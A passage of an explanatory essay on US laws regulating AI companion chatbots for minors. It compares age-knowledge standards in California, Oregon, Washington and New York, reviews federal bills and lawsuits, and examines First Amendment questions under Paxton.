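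Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in October 2025. Newsday reported that it would have barred companies from offering chatbots to minors unless they could ensure that the chatbots were incapable of sexual conversation or of encouraging self-harm. Newsom feared that this could lead to "a total ban" on minors' use. His concern was reasonable, because no practical number of tests can prove that a chatbot will never produce a prohibited reply. SB 1119 instead requires "reasonable measures", a standard that a company can meet even if its filter sometimes fails.

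### The same 15-year-old under three kinds of duty

A 15-year-old might sign up for a companion app with a birth date that makes them 21. Their protection then depends on whether the law requires the provider to protect only users it knows are minors, to find out each user's age, or to protect all users.

As of December 2026, California's SB 243 requires break reminders and special limits on sexual images only for users the provider knows are minors. A teenager who enters a false birth date therefore gets neither. If the teenager later writes "I'm 15", the provider might still argue that it didn't know, because none of its staff had read the message. That argument would be harder to make in Oregon, where the provider needs only a reason to believe the user is a minor. Washington's law would protect the teenager even without such a clue if the app was directed to minors.

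A knowledge standard can penalise a company for trying to identify minors. If a provider identified 10,000 Californian minors and failed to send each of them one required reminder, it could owe $10 million if each could show an injury. A competitor that never tried to identify minors would owe nothing for the same omission. COPPA creates a similar incentive not to find out users' ages.

New York's new law removes that incentive. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bars providers from offering "unsafe" features to anyone until they have used an approved method to establish that the user isn't a minor. Unless the attorney general sets different rules, a provider may accept a user's claim to be under 18 but not a claim to be an adult. The 15-year-old's false birth date would therefore not unlock those features. If the app used accurate facial estimation with a challenge age of 25,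 the teenager would probably fail the check.

Adult New Yorkers who want the restricted features must also pass an age check. If five million of them took a face scan, about 630,000 would need a second check, assuming the rate NIST measured for Regula's software and ages spread evenly from 18 to 71. New York reduces the privacy risk by requiring providers to offer more than one method, at least one of which must avoid government ID or keep the user anonymous to the provider. In most cases, providers must delete the age data immediately after the check.

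The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a New York business group's response to an earlier version of the bill, objects that the duty to verify age contradicts the bill's "actual knowledge" standard. The final text does define a "covered minor" as someone the provider actually knows to be a minor. But a provider may offer an unsafe feature only if the user is not a covered minor and the provider has used a proper method to determine this. Not knowing that a user is a minor may satisfy the first condition, but the provider must still meet the second. The wording is awkward, but the bill is clearly meant to require an age check.

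A legal duty that covers all users protects a 15-year-old whatever birth date they enter. New York's first law requires reminders every three hours that the chatbot isn't human, and these go to all users. California's rules on suicide also cover everyone. Such duties make sense when adults lose little from them. Reading a reminder takes an adult a few seconds, but a ban on romantic characters would remove the main reason some adults pay for a companion chatbot.

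SB 1119 lets a provider choose between checking ages and applying its protections to every user. A provider that checks ages starts with the age signal that California's law on operating systems will require from January 2027. Suppose a 15-year-old gives the app a false birth date. If a parent set up the phone with the correct age, the signal would differ from that date. If the teenager also lied when setting up the phone, the signal would match the false birth date, and the provider would normally treat them as an adult.

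A provider that doesn't want to check ages can apply the child protections to all its users. Adults would then have the same two-hour daily limit, which the provider could lift only if it had actual knowledge that the user was an adult. A company running a homework service might accept this, but one running a romantic companion app almost certainly wouldn't.

SB 1119 would also apply to companies that exclude children. Replika's terms admit only adults, but its developer could no longer rely on those terms alone. It would have to determine users' ages and publish how it does so.

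### How far New York's list reaches

New York's list of 12 unsafe features covers much more than sexual content and self-harm. It includes outputs that present the chatbot as a human character, express its "personal opinions", flatter the user or imply a professional relationship. It also bars the chatbot from using personal or health information that the user gave more than 12 hours earlier.

Some of these restrictions would affect ordinary uses of an assistant. A pupil studying *Romeo and Juliet* might ask ChatGPT to answer questions as Juliet, who is a fictional human. An adult who mentioned a nut allergy last week would have to pass an age check before the chatbot could use that earlier conversation to suggest dinner. Gluck, who analyses AI legislation for the Future of Privacy Forum, told LaCasse that it is "unclear where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior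 begins".

A provider can avoid checking ages by removing every unsafe feature for all its users. Few adults would miss encouragement to self-harm or secrecy, so a provider would have good reason to remove those for everyone. Memory and role-play are more valuable, so the provider of a large assistant will probably check the ages of New Yorkers who want them. Because penalties can reach $25,000 per violation, a cautious company might also remove harmless features from minors' accounts.

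In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the think tank ITIF, Ambrose (2026) opposes age verification and blanket bans for chatbots and prefers transparency, parental controls and targeted safeguards. With parental controls, other adults don't need an age check, but the controls help only children whose parents use them. SB 1119 partly solves this by keeping the strict settings on for a child without a linked parent, though the service still has to have the child's age right.

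### Federal bills

Congress has considered several bills on minors and chatbots. The best known is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. As introduced, it would bar minors from AI companions and require chatbot providers to verify the age of every user. Adults as well as minors would then need stronger proof of age than a stated birth date.

The GUARD Act was not among the three federal chatbot bills that Gluck and Fryc listed as advancing in late August 2026:

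- The KIDS Act had passed the House of Representatives. It includes a reminder every three hours that a chatbot isn't human.
- The CHATBOT Act, sponsored by Senator Ted Cruz, had passed a Senate committee.
- The Youth AI Privacy Act, sponsored by Senator Ed Markey, had also passed a committee.

The two chambers disagree about how strict the rules should be. Several senators called the House's package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. By contrast, Mullin (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* that Cruz's bill would impose a single approach on families with different needs.

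Newer proposals include the SAFE KIDS Act, which Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced in June (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). In July, Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted proposed parental safeguards and a ban on romantic interactions with children (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026). None of these bills appears to have become law, and in late October LaCasse still described the states as acting in place of the federal government.

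The federal government has also tried to limit state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department, the ABA Journal reported. The order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the task force would have to win in court. The order also told officials drafting a proposed federal law not to override states' child-safety protections, which makes companion laws a less likely target than other AI laws. Spring slides from the law firm FKKS (2026) reported no action by the task force. They also noted a March federal framework calling on Congress to create a single national standard.

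A national standard would simplify compliance for companies that now face different definitions and reminder intervals in each state. It could also weaken protection if Congress adopted a rule like the House's three-hour reminder and overrode California's time limits.

### Lawsuits and settlements

The best-documented financial consequences so far have come from private lawsuits under older liability law. In early 2026, Character.AI and Google settled several cases over minors' use of chatbots, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*. Some involved deaths.

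The families sued over events that happened before the companion laws took effect, so the settlements don't show how well those laws work. They do show that a company can face claims without a special statute. But a lawsuit usually comes after a child has been harmed, and the family has to connect that harm to the product. SB 243 makes some claims easier because a missing notice or reminder is simple to prove, although the plaintiff still has to show an injury from it.

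### What *Paxton* decided

Laws requiring age checks for chatbots may conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The most important precedent is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, which the US Supreme Court decided on 27 June 2025. The court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that requires commercial websites to verify that visitors are adults if more than a third of the site's content is sexual material harmful to minors.

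Justice Clarence Thomas's majority opinion reasoned in roughly this way.

1. A state may keep minors from sexual material that is obscene for them, even if adults have a right to see it.
2. That power includes requiring proof of age, because otherwise a minor could easily get around the restriction.
3. Adults have no right to avoid the age check altogether, so the law burdens their protected speech only incidentally.
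4. The law therefore has to pass intermediate scrutiny. It must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

The majority found that the Texas law met this test. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that the Court should have applied strict scrutiny, a tougher test, because the law burdened adults' access to lawful speech based on its content.

A companion chatbot built for explicit sexual role-play is fairly similar to the websites in *Paxton*, so a state could argue that the company should check ages before generating material that is obscene for minors. The law would still need a replacement for the one-third threshold, because a chatbot has no fixed set of pages to count and might write nothing sexual for one user and almost entirely sexual material for another.

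### Why the decision may not cover other conversations

The argument in *Paxton* begins with the premise that minors have no right to material that is obscene for them. Most of what chatbots write is not obscene for minors, and minors have a right to most other speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's restrictions on selling violent video games to minors and refused to create a new category of unprotected speech for violent content directed at children. A state that wanted to keep teenagers from a chatbot's political opinions or its portrayal of Juliet would face the same objection, that minors have a right to this speech.

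Adults could also object to a law that requires proof of age before they can discuss an illness with a chatbot or ask its opinion, because the check burdens speech that both adults and minors have a right to receive. The law's defenders would then find it much harder to call the burden incidental to keeping minors away from material they have no right to see.

States can reply that they are regulating a product's design. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) describes companion chatbots as capable of "prolonged, personalized, and emotionally adaptive conversations" that may lead to emotional dependence. A daily time limit or a ban on push notifications applies regardless of what the chatbot writes, although it still limits access to speech. A ban on flattery or personal opinions is harder to defend as a design rule, because the provider must control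 the content of the replies to comply.

Courts also have to decide whether a chatbot's replies are speech at all. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* is a mother's lawsuit over the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida was not prepared, at that stage, to treat Character.AI's output as speech, and let most of the claims continue. The ruling was not a decision on a companion-chatbot law. The argument against treating replies as speech is that no person chose the words. The arguments for it are that the company trains and instructs the model and that users have their own interest in receiving information.

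Required notices are easier to defend in court than restrictions. The Supreme Court has allowed states to require companies to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell. A reminder that a chatbot is AI fits that description well. California's suitability notice is closer to an opinion, but it is worded so cautiously that a company would struggle to show it was false.

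The new laws in New York and California both contain severability clauses, which let a court strike down one provision and keep the rest. A court could strike down New York's restriction on personal opinions but leave its restriction on sexual content in force. The 15-year-old with the false birth date might then still be unable to start a sexual role-play, but could have a companion that expressed personal opinions and remembered everything the teenager had told it.
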